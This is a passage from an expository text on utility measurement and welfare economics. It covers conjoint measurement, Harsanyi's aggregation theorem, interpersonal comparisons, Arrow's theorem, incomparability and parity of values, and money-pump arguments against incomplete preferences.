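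Caldini accuses economists who call difference comparisons meaningless of "epistemological laziness", but concedes that nobody yet knows whether such comparisons can be observed and reproduced. They are hard to observe partly because nobody ever faces a choice between two improvements with different starting points. We could turn the comparison between [y → x] and [w → z] into a choice by offering someone either a coin toss between x and w or one between y and z. If expected utility theory is correct, the first coin toss is better exactly when the first improvement is greater. But this reintroduces risk, which comparing improvements directly was meant to avoid.

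### Trading one good for another

Trade-offs between goods can yield a scale without lotteries or judgements about the size of an improvement. For example, the woman who ranks bundles of cinema tickets and paperbacks by the product xy finds two tickets and one paperback exactly as good as one ticket and two paperbacks. A second paperback therefore makes up for dropping from two tickets to one, and we can use that loss as a unit of measurement.

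| With two tickets | Equally good with one ticket | Increase that makes up for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 paperback | 2 paperbacks | From 1 to 2 |
| 2 paperbacks | 4 paperbacks | From 2 to 4 |
| 4 paperbacks | 8 paperbacks | From 4 to 8 |

Each of these increases makes up for the same loss, so we can treat them as equal steps and give 1, 2, 4 and 8 paperbacks the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. Measurement theorists call such a series a standard sequence. If we use the loss of a paperback as the unit instead, 1, 2, 4 and 8 tickets get the same four scores. A bundle's total score is its ticket score plus its paperback score. Eight tickets with one paperback, four with two, two with four, and one with eight all score 3, and she finds all four bundles equally good. Using a smaller loss as the unit would give finer steps.

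The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed this method, known as additive conjoint measurement, in 1964. A standard sequence measures value in the way that rods laid end to end measure length. Debreu had already derived additive utilities geometrically in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), first published in 1960. A graph with tickets on the horizontal axis and paperbacks on the vertical axis has vertical lines of equal tickets, horizontal lines of equal paperbacks, and indifference curves that cross both. Debreu used a theorem about when such a pattern is equivalent to three families of parallel straight lines. If we can stretch or squeeze the two axes until the indifference curves become parallel straight lines, the bundles have additive scores.

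The functions xy, ln(xy) and −1/(xy) all fit the woman's ranking. Of the three, only ln(xy) is the sum of a number for tickets and a number for paperbacks, and any other continuous sum of this kind that fits her ranking is a positive affine transformation of it. So if we require a bundle's score to be the sum of the scores of its two goods, her ranking of bundles determines a cardinal scale.

This requirement needs a justification, because it assumes that the two goods are not complementary in Edgeworth and Pareto's sense, though they are if the function xy measures value. The same problem arises with momentum, which is mass times velocity. If we ranked moving objects by their momentum and built standard sequences of masses and velocities, the resulting scale would be the logarithm of momentum. Physicists use momentum itself, partly because the total stays the same in a collision, which we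 can't infer from the ranking alone. We likewise need some reason beyond the ranking to treat an additive scale as the measure of how much better one bundle is than another.

Many rankings cannot be represented by additive scores. The main condition is separability, which means that the ranking of some goods does not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose someone prefers white wine to red with fish, but red to white with beef. Adding a score for the wine to a score for the food cannot represent this preference, because white would need both a higher score than red and a lower one. If at least three goods matter, separability for every group of goods, together with continuity, is enough for additive scores. If only two matter, the ranking must meet a further condition, such as that steps in one good which are equal when measured against one change in the other good are also equal when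 measured against a different change.

Ethicists disagree about separability, which requires that the value of a part not depend on the whole it belongs to. The British philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a whole can be better or worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose a spectator feels either pleasure or distress at what happens to somebody else. Moore would say that pleasure is better if the other person is rescued, but that distress is better if the other person is tortured. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, would say that the spectator's pleasure is better in both cases, other things being equal. Only the hedonist's ranking is separable here, so we have to settle an ethical question before we can use the method on cases like this.

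Independence is a kind of separability that applies to the tickets in Allais's table instead of to goods. It requires that the prize on tickets 12 to 100 not affect how the prizes on the other tickets rank. Separability is easier to defend for tickets than for goods, because a diner has the wine and the fish together, while nobody receives the prizes on two different tickets.

These theorems don't guarantee that the different methods will lead to the same scale. The trustees might put 20 opening hours at 0.5 when they compare improvements and at 0.6 when they compare lotteries. Both theorems would still hold, since each is about a different ranking. Caldini complains that economists still use "cardinal utility" for many formally distinct concepts.

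### Between an order and a cardinal scale

We can vary probabilities as finely as we like, so lotteries can place even three outcomes exactly on a scale. Comparisons of improvements usually need many outcomes to do the same. Suppose the trustees refuse to consider lotteries and say only that going from C to B is a greater improvement than going from B to A. If C is at 0 and A is at 1, B could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. We know more than the order, but not whether B is at 0.7 or 0.9. Gerasimou points out that with finitely many outcomes, a ranking of differences gives a fully cardinal scale only when neighbouring outcomes are equally spaced. Otherwise, the information usually falls between ordinal and cardinal.

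The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2006 that ordinal and cardinal are two levels of measurability among several. He compares assumptions about utility by the set of utility functions that each one allows. An order allows far more functions than a full cardinal scale does, and concavity falls between them. If we know only that a household is better off with more income, and that each extra pound does no more good than the one before, then √m, ln m and −1/m could all represent its utility, where m is its income, but m² could not.

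Sets of functions are useful here because a list of permitted transformations, of the kind Stevens used to classify scales, doesn't work well for concavity. Squaring m^0.25 gives m^0.5, which is still concave, but squaring m^0.75 gives m^1.5, which is not. So whether squaring is permitted depends on the original function.

Concavity alone settles some questions about differences. It implies that raising the household's income from £10,000 to £20,000 is at least as great an improvement as raising it from £20,000 to £30,000. It doesn't determine how the first improvement compares with a rise from £20,000 to £50,000, which is a greater improvement if value is ln m and a smaller one if value is −1/m, both of which are concave. But if the household's good over two years is the sum of its good in each, concavity implies that £20,000 in both years is at least as good as £10,000 in one and £30,000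 in the other.

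## Can utilities be read as amounts of good and added across people?

Economists often judge a policy by adding up the utilities of the people it affects. For the total to measure how much good the policy does, each person's utilities must measure how good outcomes are for that person, and a unit of one person's utility must represent the same amount of good as a unit of another's. Utilities derived from lotteries need not meet either condition.

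### Two explanations of the same choices

After von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem, economists disagreed about whether it had brought back the measurable utility of Jevons and Edgeworth. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that the same word meant different things in the old and new theories. William Baumol agreed in 1958, calling the new index "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense (quoted in Econlib 2015). Part of this dispute was about words. According to Baccelli and Mongin's *Choice-based cardinal utility* (2016), many participants overlooked that lottery utilities are cardinal only relative to the expected utility formula. But Ellsberg and Baumol had also noticed a real difference between the two kinds of utility, because a single utility curve mixes how good outcomes are for a person with how she feels about risk.

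Suppose Maya and Omar are each offered an even chance of an income of £10,000 or £90,000, and each finds this exactly as good as £40,000 for certain. The utility function √m, where m is income, fits their answers, because the square roots of 10,000 and 90,000 are 100 and 300, and their average is 200, the square root of 40,000. Suppose the function also fits every other choice they make between lotteries. Their reasons may still differ. Maya might get less good out of each extra pound than out of the one before, with £40,000 halfway between the other two incomes in how good it is for her. Omar might get the same amount of good out of every pound, but dislike risk enough to accept a certain income £10,000 below the gamble's average of £50,000.

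| | Maya | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare from an income of m | √m | m |
| Attitude to risk in welfare | Neutral | Averse |
| Certain income as good as the gamble | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Gain in welfare from £10,000 to £40,000 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Gain in welfare from £40,000 to £90,000 | 100 | 50,000 |

Welfare here means how good an outcome is for the person concerned. The units in the two columns are unrelated, so the table doesn't show that Omar gains more than Maya. Maya's lottery utilities measure her welfare, but Omar's don't measure his, because they make his two gains look equal when the second gain in welfare is two-thirds larger than the first.

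Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, gives four explanations of a single curve like this one. In one, each extra dollar does more good than the last, but the person dislikes risk so strongly that the utility curve still flattens out. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, likewise treat a person's attitude to gambles as depending on an independent attitude to "pure risk" as well as on the marginal utility of money.

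### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, we can rank policies by adding up people's lottery utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem for a fixed group of people and a finite set of outcomes. It has three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
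- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is a Pareto principle.

The conclusion is that we can choose a lottery utility function for each person so that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when it gives a higher sum of expected utilities across people.

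None of the premises involves addition, but an example shows where it comes from. Suppose Ann and Ben are both ill, and each cares only about their own cure. Let V be the utility function for the overall ranking, with V = 0 if neither is cured.

1. In one coin toss, heads cures both and tails cures neither. In another, heads cures only Ann and tails cures only Ben.
2. Both tosses give Ann a 0.5 chance of a cure, and the same goes for Ben. So the tosses are equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall.
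3. The overall ranking follows expected utility, so ½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Ben).
4. Since V(neither) is 0, V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Ben).

The value of curing both is therefore the sum of the values of curing each. The same method, with other probabilities, extends the result to partial cures and larger groups.

An egalitarian might object to step 2. The first toss always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off, while the second always leaves one ill and the other healthy. If equality matters in itself, the first toss is better overall even though it is no better for either person. The economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem in 1967. If there is only one dose of medicine, and curing Ann is as good as curing Ben, expected utility theory implies that giving Ann the dose outright is as good as tossing a coin for it, even though the coin toss seems fairer.

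Defenders of the theorem can reply that unfair treatment is bad for Ben and belongs in the description of the outcome. This is like counting regret as part of the outcome in Allais's choices, and it has the same drawback, because the premises then rule out little.

### Is the total a total of welfare?

Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Harsanyi thought he had proved them right. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that, even if we grant all his premises, he had shown only that the overall ranking follows a sum of lottery utilities, which need not measure welfare.

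Suppose everyone is like Omar, so that a person's lottery utility is the square root of her welfare. One policy would give two people a welfare of 4 each, and another would give them 9 and 0. The second has more total welfare, 9 against 8. But the first has more total utility, 4 against 3, so Harsanyi's formula favours it. Adding up square roots of welfare gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off, as prioritarians do. Dietrich argues that if people dislike risk in their own welfare, Harsanyi's "utilitarian theorem" supports prioritarianism.

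Weymark also pointed out that the overall ranking does not have to be interpreted as a ranking by sums. If we raise e to the power of each person's expected utility and multiply the results, we rank every lottery in the same order as we would by adding the expected utilities.

Sen held that he could judge levels of welfare and the gaps between them by introspection, without looking at choices between lotteries. Harsanyi was not persuaded, and argued that if Sen agreed that society should maximise a sum of lottery utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

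The philosopher John Broome offers a better defence of Harsanyi's position. He calls the identification of welfare with lottery utility Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people should maximise their expected welfare instead of their expected wealth. Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another. He thinks amounts of good get their meaning from our practice of weighing goods against each other. If Harsanyi's premises are true, the same utilities determine how to weigh a person's possible gains against her possible losses and her gains against other people's losses. We would then have little need for a separate quantity of welfare.

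Greaves develops this into an argument that the dispute is about language. Suppose some movers are storing cube-shaped packages, and one asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume, and the movers can know which packages are bigger without having settled that. Similarly, Greaves suggests, utilitarians before the 1940s knew what it was for one life to be better than another, but their word "well-being" did not pick out a single cardinal scale. Harsanyi was then free to choose one, just as physicists after Einstein could decide whether "mass" should mean rest mass or relativistic mass.

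Her argument is strongest if there is no good alternative to lottery utility, and she finds problems with the alternatives she considers. Counting the steps between two levels of happiness works only if there are finitely many levels between them. We could instead measure whatever in the brain produces happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, but nobody knows whether a suitable quantity exists. We could also use trade-offs between health, housing and other goods, but these goods are probably not separable. *What is risk aversion*, by contrast, argues that an extension of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory can make utility cardinal without any assumptions about attitudes to risk.

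Greaves may well be right that "well-being" was never a precise term, but the difference between Maya and Omar does not seem to be about how they use a word. Suppose Omar consistently judges that going from £40,000 to £90,000 is a greater improvement than going from £10,000 to £40,000, and his other comparisons of improvements also satisfy Alt's axioms. Then he has a second cardinal scale, and we can ask which of the two scales measures how well off he is. So the case for Bernoulli's hypothesis depends on whether such comparisons have true answers.

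For anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises, the ranking of policies is the same whether or not we call utilities amounts of good. But if we try to add up welfare directly, we have to give up a premise. In a town full of people like Omar, suppose the council can either give everyone £45,000 for certain or toss a single coin that will give everyone either £10,000 or £90,000. The toss has the higher expected total welfare, because it averages £50,000 a head. But every resident would prefer the certain income, since each thinks the toss is only as good as a certain £40,000. Maximising expected total welfare therefore means choosing an option that is worse in prospect for everyone.

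Dietrich also considers replacing each resident's gamble with the certain amount of welfare that the resident finds equally good, then adding up those amounts. This respects the residents' preferences, but the overall ranking of lotteries can violate the axioms of expected utility. He instead suggests "risk-impartial utilitarianism", which ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and gives society the average of its members' attitudes to risk.

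### Can we recover welfare from choices?

Sceptics about Bernoulli's hypothesis have had trouble saying how else to find out someone's welfare from her choices. Dietrich proposes a method that uses the same rankings of lotteries but replaces Bernoulli's assumption that people are neutral towards risk in welfare. He assumes only that their attitude to it is constant. For example, if an even chance of a welfare of 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. For well-behaved rankings, this implies that

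W = ln(ρU + 1)/ρ

where W is welfare, U is one of the person's lottery utility functions and ρ is her attitude to risk in welfare. If ρ is positive, she likes such risk, and if it is negative, she dislikes it. If it is zero, the formula reduces to W = U, which is Bernoulli's hypothesis.

To find ρ, Dietrich adds the assumption that welfare has no upper or lower limit. For Maya and Omar, with incomes above zero, let U be √m − 1, which is a positive affine transformation of √m and so represents the same choices. As income falls towards zero, U falls towards −1. Welfare must fall without limit, so ρU + 1 must fall towards 0, which requires ρ to be 1. Then W = ln √m, which is half of ln m.

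Both therefore have logarithmic welfare, so neither of my descriptions fits Dietrich's assumptions. √m cannot be Maya's welfare because it never falls below zero. Omar's attitude to risk in welfare isn't constant. If it were, adding £70,000 to both prizes in his gamble would raise his equivalent certain income from £40,000 to £110,000, but under √m it rises to about £116,600. According to the method, both like risk, because an income of £30,000 gives the same logarithmic welfare as the gamble gives on average, yet they would not swap the gamble for less than £40,000.

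The function √m belongs to a family of utility functions that economists often fit to choices about money, and every function in it gives logarithmic welfare, however cautious the person is. Dietrich counts this in the method's favour, because economists can disagree about how cautious people are and still agree about their welfare. But the result also depends heavily on the assumption that welfare has no limits. If there is a limit to how bad a low income can be, the method gives the wrong answer, and the person's choices between lotteries would not reveal the mistake. Dietrich acknowledges that other assumptions would yield other measures.

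### Comparing one person with another

Even if we knew that lottery utilities measured welfare, we could not yet add them across people. Suppose a library can open in the evenings or in the mornings, and only Ann and Ben use it.

| | Ann | Ben | Total | Total with Ann's utilities multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings | 5 | 1 | 6 | 51 |
| Mornings | 2 | 6 | 8 | 26 |

Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten is a positive affine transformation, so the new numbers represent her ranking of lotteries just as well as the old ones. But the change moves the larger total from mornings to evenings. Harsanyi's theorem implies that some choice of units gives the right overall ranking, but it doesn't determine which units those are, and that ranking might count Ann's welfare three times as heavily as Ben's. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

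In 1970 Sen set out a framework for deciding what we can conclude from different kinds of information about people's utilities. In it, a rule takes everyone's utility function and produces an overall ranking. If two sets of utility functions contain the same information, the rule has to produce the same ranking from both.

| Information | Changes that preserve it | A claim that survives | What it allows |
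|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | A different increasing function for each person | Ann is better off with evenings | Pareto comparisons, but Arrow's theorem applies |
| Cardinal utilities without comparison | u becomes au + b, with a different a and b for each person | Ann's first gain is twice her second | The same |
| Comparable levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Ben is worse off than Ann | Helping the worst-off person |
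| Comparable units | u becomes au + b, with the same a for everyone | Ben gains more than Ann loses | Adding up gains and losses |
| Comparable levels and units | u becomes au + b, with the same a and b for everyone | Both of the last two claims | Either rule, or a mixture |

If we can compare people's levels of utility, we can use the maximin rule, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. Suppose one outcome gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 6 and 5. Maximin ranks the second higher. Squaring everyone's utilities gives 81 and 1 in the first outcome and 36 and 25 in the second, and maximin still ranks the second higher. But the second outcome's total goes from being higher, at 11 against 10, to being lower, at 61 against 82, so we can't use totals to rank the outcomes. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know who they would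 be in society would choose by a maximin rule. Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment to argue that they would maximise average utility.

Adding up gains and losses requires comparable units, but not comparable levels. If the library switches from evenings to mornings, Ann loses 3 and Ben gains 5. Adding 1,000 to all of Ann's utilities makes no difference, because she still loses 3. So a utilitarian choosing between outcomes for the same group of people needs to know how much each person gains or loses, but not who is worse off.

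### Why cardinal utilities don't escape Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining a group's rankings into a complete and transitive overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
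- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always decide the overall ranking.

Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a transitive ranking. Suppose one trustee's order of preference is the roof, the class, the café. A second trustee's is the class, the café, the roof, and a third's is the café, the roof, the class. Majorities then prefer the roof to the class, the class to the café, and the café to the roof.

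Sen proved that cardinal utilities, which show how strongly each person prefers one option to another, don't avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare utilities between people. Suppose Ann's utilities for evenings and mornings are 10 and 0 in one case and 3 and 2 in another. The two pairs are equivalent on a cardinal scale, although the second looks like a much weaker preference, because replacing u with 0.1u + 2 turns 10 and 0 into 3 and 2. We can always find such a transformation when a person ranks two options in the same order in both cases, because two points determine a straight line. Without comparisons between people, we can choose a different transformation for each person.

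In Sen's version, independence means that the overall ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. The rule must therefore treat Ann's 10 and 0 like her 3 and 2, and can use only their order, so Arrow's theorem applies as before. A third option would make the size of her preference meaningful, because we could say that evenings beat mornings by twice as much as mornings beat closing the library. But under independence, the rule still cannot use that information when it ranks evenings against mornings.

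### Setting the units by range or by money

One way to make units comparable is to give each person's worst option a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1, and add up the results. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, lists this method, called relative utilitarianism, among those that try to avoid comparisons between people. The method has some appeal as a fair procedure because nobody can gain influence by reporting larger numbers for every option.

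This method gets around Arrow's theorem by violating independence, which can have odd results. Suppose a third reader, Carl, joins Ann in preferring evenings, while Ben still prefers mornings. With only two options, everyone gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so the method amounts to a majority vote, and evenings win by 2 to 1. Then the council adds a third option, closing the library. Ann and Carl think closing is far worse than either set of hours, so they give it 0 and raise mornings to 0.9. Ben can never come in the evening, so he gives 0 to both evenings and closing. Mornings now beat evenings by 2.8 to 2, although nobody wants the library to close and nobody's welfare under the other two options has changed.

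We could prevent this by always measuring from the worst life a person could have to the best, instead of using the options on the council's list. But then we would have to assume that everyone's best possible life is equally good, and everyone's worst equally bad. This assumption is itself a comparison between people, and it may be false if, say, an incurable illness limits how good one person's life can be. If we use only the council's options, the method ignores how much each person has at stake. If a new road would destroy one person's home and save another a minute's drive, both people's utilities still range from 0 to 1.

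Money is another common unit. We can add up how much people would pay for the option they prefer and choose the option with the larger total. Suppose a council can afford either a bus route or a marina. A man with an income of £10,000 would pay up to £400 a year for the bus route, and a woman with an income of £200,000 would pay up to £1,000 a year for the marina. The marina has the larger total in pounds. But if each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their income, paying £400 would lower his welfare by about 0.041 units and paying £1,000 would lower hers by about 0.005, so he has about eight times as much at stake.

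For this reason, Pivato objects that using money as the unit favours the rich. Some economists defend it by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers. Here, the woman could pay the man £500 and both would be better off than with the bus. But if she doesn't pay him, he loses. We could correct for the difference in income by giving his pounds more weight, but to choose the weight we would have to compare his welfare with hers, which using money was meant to avoid.

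Dietrich's method needs a similar assumption before anyone can add up the welfare it finds. He suggests setting everyone's welfare to zero at a reference point, such as the poverty line, and setting a small change from that point to have the same effect on everyone's welfare. For income, this means an extra pound at the poverty line does everyone the same amount of good. Dietrich warns that this is "far from innocent". *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that economists have never really settled on a practical way to measure utility that allows comparison between people.

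But many decisions need only a rough comparison. Pivato imagines that Zara and her family are healthy and safe, while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp. Few would dispute that Zara is better off, even if we could not rank two people in similar circumstances. Pivato adds that people already make such comparisons within their own lives. Someone who says she was happier at university than at school is comparing two people with different personalities and tastes, and someone deciding whether to start psychotherapy is choosing between different future selves.

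Rough comparisons can also be enough for sums. When the library switches from evenings to mornings, Ann loses 3 of her units and Ben gains 5 of his, so the switch does more good than harm if one of Ann's units is worth less than 5/3 of Ben's. We can therefore choose mornings if we know only that her units are worth between half and one and a half times as much as his. If the upper limit is twice as much, the comparison doesn't settle which option is better. Pivato notes that in such a case there may be an exact answer that we don't know, or there may be no fact about which option has the greater total.

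## Can all valuable things be compared?

Someone may know a great deal about two options and still be unable to rank them. The theorems that turn rankings into numbers normally assume completeness, which means that for any two options, either one ranks above the other or they rank equally. Philosophers who doubt this assumption usually start with choices between very different goods, such as two careers.

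### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Nadia can become a lawyer on £60,000 a year or a clarinettist. She has looked into both careers, and neither seems better than the other. If they were equally good, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer would make law the better career. The rise would make law better than it was, but it doesn't seem to make law better than the clarinet. So the two careers can't have been equally good.

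The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist in 1986, and Ruth Chang later named the reasoning the small-improvement argument. According to *Incommensurable Values*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Luce had already published a version about preferences in 1958, which he attributed to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed the argument in 1974.

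The argument relies on transitivity, which implies that if law and the clarinet are equally good, anything better than law is also better than the clarinet. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that the argument can't refute completeness unless we already have some reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity. This objection is fair for preferences, since people's feelings of indifference are often not transitive. But we do seem to have such a reason for value, because if two things are exactly as good as each other, it is hard to see how a third could be better than only one of them.

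### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

If the lawyer's salary rose slowly from £10,000 to £1 million, the clarinet would clearly be the better career for Nadia at the bottom of the range, and law would clearly be better at the top. Philosophers disagree about how the two careers compare in between.

Perhaps the careers are equally good at one exact salary, and we don't know what it is. If it is £64,000, the clarinet is better than law at both £60,000 and £60,500, so the argument's first premise is false, even if it seems true to Nadia. *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability* (Flanigan and Halstead, 2018) defends this kind of explanation. Epistemicism is the theory that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know, so that an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. It is hard to say what could make the salary £64,000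 and not £64,001, and Nadia might still have no idea even if she knew everything about how both lives would go.

John Broome thinks that "better" is vague. For salaries between, say, £50,000 and £90,000, it would be neither true nor false that law is the better career, just as for some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald. Most philosophers who take this view add that either one career is better or the two are equally good, but that it is indeterminate which of these is true.

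Broome also argues that vagueness rules out any range of salaries at which law is definitely not better than, worse than or as good as the clarinet. He thinks nobody can deny that such a range would have vague edges. At some salary near the top, it would then be false that the clarinet is better, but indeterminate whether law is. According to what Broome calls the collapsing principle, this is enough to make law better, so the salary can't be on a vague edge.

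The principle has many critics, and it is easy to invent a counterexample. Suppose a basketball coach ranks one player above another exactly when the first is tall and the second is not. If one player is borderline tall and the other is definitely short, it is false that the short player ranks higher, and indeterminate whether the borderline player does. It does not follow that the borderline player ranks higher. Broome could reply that this ranking is artificial, but then he needs some other reason to think that "better" obeys the principle. The simpler argument for his view is that we need vagueness anyway, and it explains Nadia's difficulty without any new relation between the careers.

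Raz accepted the argument and concluded that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang accepts that description, but reserves the word "incomparable" for things that stand in no positive relation of value. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that careers like these can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

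Chang's main argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She thinks that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so we can work back up the series, one sculptor at a time, and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

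In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The same reasoning would show that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes a man bald. Boot holds that the small-improvement argument supports Raz's incomparability rather than a fourth relation. These objections seem right, but Wlodek Rabinowicz gives parity a clearer meaning. On his account, one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either.

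The label matters for some theories of choice. Amartya Sen held that we are justified in choosing any option that is not worse than another, so Nadia may choose either career. Chang requires the chosen option to be better than, equal to or on a par with the alternative, so neither choice would be justified if the careers were incomparable in her sense. The label matters less for measurement, because on every view except ignorance, the two careers have no determinate order that a single utility function could represent.

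### Using several utility functions at once

A set of utility functions can represent an ordering in which some options can't be compared. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high a number, and the two are incomparable if some functions give the first a higher number and others give the second a higher number. Here are two functions, u and v, that fit the example after adding a third, much worse career.

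| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 7 | 4 |
| Law with a £500 rise | 8 | 5 |
| Clarinet | 5 | 6 |
| Clarinet with a £500 rise | 6 | 7 |
| Shop work | 3 | 3 |

Both functions rank law with the rise above law without it, but only one ranks law with the rise above the clarinet. Both rank every other career above shop work. Someone who thinks that "better" is vague can treat each function as one way of making the word precise. One career is then definitely better than another if every such function ranks it higher.

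Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned in 1944 that a theory without completeness might use a vector of utilities, but they didn't work it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the general result in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). If there are finitely many outcomes, or they form a suitably bounded range, a transitive ordering of lotteries satisfies independence and continuity if and only if some set of utility functions represents it. This means that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

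The set is unique in a looser sense than a single utility function. We can apply a positive affine transformation to any member, and we can also add new members, such as u + v, since anything better on both u and v is better on their sum.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had instead looked for one function that gives a higher expected utility to the better of any two comparable lotteries. The sum u + v does this, giving law 11, the clarinet 11 and law with the rise 13. But it also ranks law with the rise above the clarinet, and we can't tell from the numbers that the original ordering left that comparison open. A 2002 draft of the paper by Dubra and colleagues makes the same general point, that we can't recover an incomplete ordering from a function of Aumann's kind.

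Even with these gaps, we can still compare the sizes of some improvements. Going from shop work to the clarinet adds 2 on u and 3 on v, while the lawyer's rise adds 1 on each, so going to the clarinet is the greater improvement on both functions and on every function we can build from them. Going from shop work to law adds 4 on u but only 1 on v, so there is no answer to whether it is a greater improvement than going from shop work to the clarinet.

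### Dimensions of value

It makes more sense to treat the functions in the set as different reasonable ways of weighting the dimensions of value, such as income and creative satisfaction. A large gain in satisfaction can then make up for a small loss of income on every weighting, while in closer cases the weightings may disagree and neither career ranks above the other. If each function instead measured a single dimension, too many options would be incomparable, because a career with far more satisfaction and £1 a year less would not be better than the alternative.

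In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz (2023) define a dimension as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value is responsive. From this they derive Strong Pareto, the principle that if one thing is better than another on some dimension and at least as good on all the others, it is better overall.

Chang has argued against the principle that if one thing is at least as good as another in every respect, it is at least as good overall. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. The second might be worse overall because the extra pleasure unbalances it. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if imbalance makes a life worse, then balance is a third dimension. If we score balance as minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning, the lives score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), and the principle no longer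 implies that the second is at least as good. The reply works, but if we can answer every counterexample by adding a dimension, we learn little from the principle until we have an independent way to list the dimensions.

They reject a stronger principle, that a thing is better overall if it is better on one dimension and merely not worse on the rest. Suppose the dimensions are the welfare of three people, and that life as a teacher and life as a journalist are incomparable, even if one of them comes with a small pay rise.

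| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Journalist | Teacher with a rise | Teacher |
| Ben | Teacher | Journalist | Teacher with a rise |
| Carl | Teacher with a rise | Teacher | Journalist |

A is better than B for Carl and incomparable with it for the other two, so the stronger principle ranks A above B. It also ranks B above C because of Ann, and C above A because of Ben, so the rankings form a circle. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that incomparability on one dimension can itself be a reason to call two things incomparable overall, so we can't ignore it the way we would ignore a tie.

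### Money pumps

Gaps in someone's preferences may allow other people to exploit her. Suppose Nadia holds an offer of the law job with the rise, at £60,500. A stranger offers to swap it for the clarinet career, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer the law job. He then offers to swap the clarinet career for the law job at £60,000, and she accepts for the same reason. She is now £500 a year worse off than when she started. If he sells the rise back to her for a fee, he can start again. Philosophers call this scheme a money pump.

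Nothing in Nadia's preferences makes her accept either offer. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, grants that this makes it a poor scheme for the stranger, who might end up having merely swapped one job for another. But he argues that it still shows that the first swap is irrational:

1. It is irrational to accept both offers, because Nadia knowingly gives up £500 a year for nothing.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and her beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
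3. The second choice is not. By then the job at £60,500 has gone, and she doesn't prefer the clarinet to the job at £60,000.
4. So the first choice is irrational if she goes on to accept the second offer. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later, so it is irrational in any case.

This leads to a rule of precaution. She should not give up an option to face a choice between a slightly worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to that version. The rule protects her from the first scheme, but Gustafsson then uses it to construct one that she can't escape. The stranger makes up to four offers, and stops as soon as she accepts one:

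- the law job at £60,000
- the law job at £59,500
- the clarinet career
- the clarinet career with £500 a year less.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the job at £60,500. She reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth, she might choose either the worse-paid clarinet career or her original job, so at the third, the rule requires her to take the clarinet career at full pay. At the second, she is in effect choosing between the law job at £59,500 and the clarinet career, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave her with the job at £59,500, and can't get her anything she prefers to the job at £60,000. So the rule requires her to accept the first offer, and she earns £500 a year less than if she had refused all four.

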